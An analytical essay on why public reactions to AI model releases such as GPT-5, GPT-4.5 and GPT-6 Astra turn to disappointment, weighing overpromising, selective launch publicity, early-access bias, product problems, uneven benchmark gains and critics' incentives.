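Companies have good reasons to promise too much. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* argues that OpenAI had tied GPT-5 both to the progress towards AGI that investors had paid for and to the need for a model cheap enough to run for hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users. A single release could hardly satisfy both groups, and the one OpenAI built served the users.

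If this explanation is right, the most extravagant promises should lead to the worst letdowns, and for much of the history they did. The Navy's conscious perceptron, the thinking machines of Strategic Computing and MD Anderson's "mission to eradicate cancer" all ended in disappointment, and o3's December scores led to a smaller letdown. GPT-4.5 fits less well. Altman warned at its launch that it would not crush benchmarks, and people were disappointed anyway, although he had spent the previous two years hinting at more. Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" was bolder than anything OpenAI had said about GPT-5, but the first complaints about GPT-6 Astra were mostly about the claim and the price rather than what the model could do.

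Critics also focused on the wrong promise. Futurism reported that Altman had promised in February 2025 that the leap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be "similar" to the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and said this could not be further from the truth. But METR's time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so he came fairly close to keeping that promise. He broke his promise of "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything".

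Companies also put the most favorable evidence first when they launch a model. OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra described it as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and included an endorsement from the makers of Devin, a coding agent, who had tested it before release. A version of the page also quoted Greg Burnham of Epoch AI as saying, in effect, that one era was ending and another beginning (OpenAI). A month later Burnham co-wrote the study in which Astra did no piece of Epoch AI's own work well enough to use. He could have been sincere both times, since the launch was mainly about mathematics, but only his quote was on the page that most people read.

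Early access has a similar effect. For first impressions of GPT-5, Interconnects sent readers to people who had tried it in advance, including Tyler Cowen, who had declared o3 AGI that April. Suppose 60% of all specialists will like a model, but 90% of those with early access do, because the company invited people who liked the last one. Reported approval will fall by 30 points when the rest get access, and the press can write that excitement has cooled, although no one has changed their mind. Marcus complained of this imbalance over GPT-6 Astra. But early access doesn't reliably produce praise, as the reviews of GPT-6.2 Astra showed within minutes.

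### Products that failed where the model did not

Some of the anger was about price, limits, routing and tone. If those were the real problem, complaints should stop once the company fixes them, and people who use the model outside the product should like it. The second prediction held for GPT-5. Interconnects reported on launch day that voters on LMArena, where ChatGPT's message limits didn't apply, had ranked it first in every category. That same week, a user quoted by Calcalist compared its writing to "asking a math professor to be Emily Dickinson".

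This explanation does less well on the first test. OpenAI restored GPT-4o and raised the limits within days, but the articles about a wall came afterwards. A bad first week can explain why journalists were ready to believe progress had stalled, but it can't explain the argument they made, which was about pretraining.

It is also hard to separate the product from the model. Second Thoughts points out that a system able to solve doctoral-level mathematics problems often couldn't tell which questions needed thought. In a person, this would seem to be a lack of judgement rather than a packaging problem. The same goes for GPT-6.2 Astra's tendency to abandon jobs early.

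Price is a clearer example. GPT-4.5 cost about thirty times as much to use as GPT-5 later did, and fewer people would have called it a failure at a tenth of the price. Watson for Oncology also suffered from high cost and poor links to hospital records, but better links would not have taught it which patients lived longer. Better packaging would not have fixed errors like "maritime piglets" in the translation programs of the 1960s.

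### Gains where few people look

A model can improve a great deal without getting noticeably better at what most people ask of it. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, giving the score to expect from a model at each level of the index. Everyday questions can be treated the same way. Let the chance of a good answer be

p = 1 / (1 + e^−((m − d)/5)),

where m is the model's score and d is the difficulty of the question on the same scale. The 5 and the difficulties here are invented. For a recipe with d = 120, a model that goes from 140 to 150 raises its chance of a good answer from 98.2% to 99.8%. For a hard proof with d = 150, the same ten points raise it from 12% to 50%. The mathematician sees a different machine, and the cook sees the same one.

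GPT-6 Astra fits this pattern. Lee reports that it set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of the index but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Programmers who found little to be excited about were judging it in the area where it had gained less.

The response to GPT-5 was nearly the opposite of the prediction. Casual users had the most to gain, because few of them had used a reasoning model, while the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told reporters the improvements were "much more marginal than I thought". Interconnects had guessed that insiders watching the livestream would be disappointed and 99% of ChatGPT's users would be happy. The users who protested the removal of GPT-4o count against the second half of that guess, but they were objecting to GPT-5's manner.

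### Critics who gain from their verdicts

Wildeford compares a model release to Groundhog Day, when a groundhog in Pennsylvania supposedly predicts how much winter is left. Each release gives commentators a chance to announce whether an AI winter is coming. A firm verdict on the first day attracts more readers than a careful one a month later.

Quick judgments can soon be out of date, though. On 3 September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The version dated 9 September (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put Astra 6 points ahead of Sol and level with Fable 5.1, at about 40% of Fable's cost per task. A columnist who called Astra a sideways move on launch day was relying on a ranking that changed within a week.

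Marcus's verdicts depend at least somewhat on the model, which is evidence against the idea that critics simply sell gloom. On the day GPT-5 launched, he wrote in *GPT-5 hot take* that it was "obviously not AGI" and was not the leap people had expected, but also that its pricing was good and its real-world performance an open question. Those judgements have held up. His remark that AGI in 2027 looked more remote by the day has held up less well, as forecasters have since moved their dates earlier. He was warmer about GPT-6 Astra, although a harsh review would have suited his reputation better.

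Earlier critics also had a stake in their verdicts, including Lighthill and the supporters of symbolic AI who dismissed the perceptron. But Minsky and Papert's theorems were correct, and the robots Lighthill criticized did not work as promised.

Those who deny that AI is stalling have interests too. The newsletter Obsolete, which accused the Financial Times of choosing its story before gathering the evidence, worries that a public bored by small improvements will stop supporting safety measures. That gives it a reason to stress how fast AI is moving. This motive doesn't make its benchmark comparison wrong, just as Marcus's interests don't make his criticism wrong.

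### Which explanations can be true together

A general slowdown and more frequent releases cannot both explain smaller improvements over the same period. If each release improves less only because releases come more often, the yearly pace of progress does not fall, as it would in a general slowdown. The pace has risen since 2024, which supports the explanation based on frequent releases. A slowdown in pretraining alone is compatible with that rise, and it probably made the improvements between releases even smaller. OpenAI's largest model improved too little to justify its price, so the company put its gains into reasoning models with other names, which left less for GPT-5 to add.

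Promises and names raise what people expect of a launch, while frequent releases reduce what any one launch can add. All three applied to GPT-5, and its router also broke.

The idea that gains go unnoticed fits less well with product failure. People whose questions the old model already answered well have little reason to be disappointed by a new one, and at worst should be indifferent. When such people are angry, as they were over GPT-4o, something they valued has probably got worse or disappeared. Critics' incentives are compatible with all the other explanations, so they explain little by themselves. They help explain how fast and how loudly a verdict spreads, but a company that has promised an expert in anything can expect criticism from unbiased people too.

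How much each cause contributed is a guess. No published study seems to have asked the same people what they expected of a model before its release and what they thought of it a month later. Votes on LMArena measure preference, and usage figures measure curiosity as much as satisfaction. Researchers could easily test the effect of a name by giving one model to two groups of users, telling one group that it was GPT-5 and the other that it was an update to o3, and asking both how much AI had improved.
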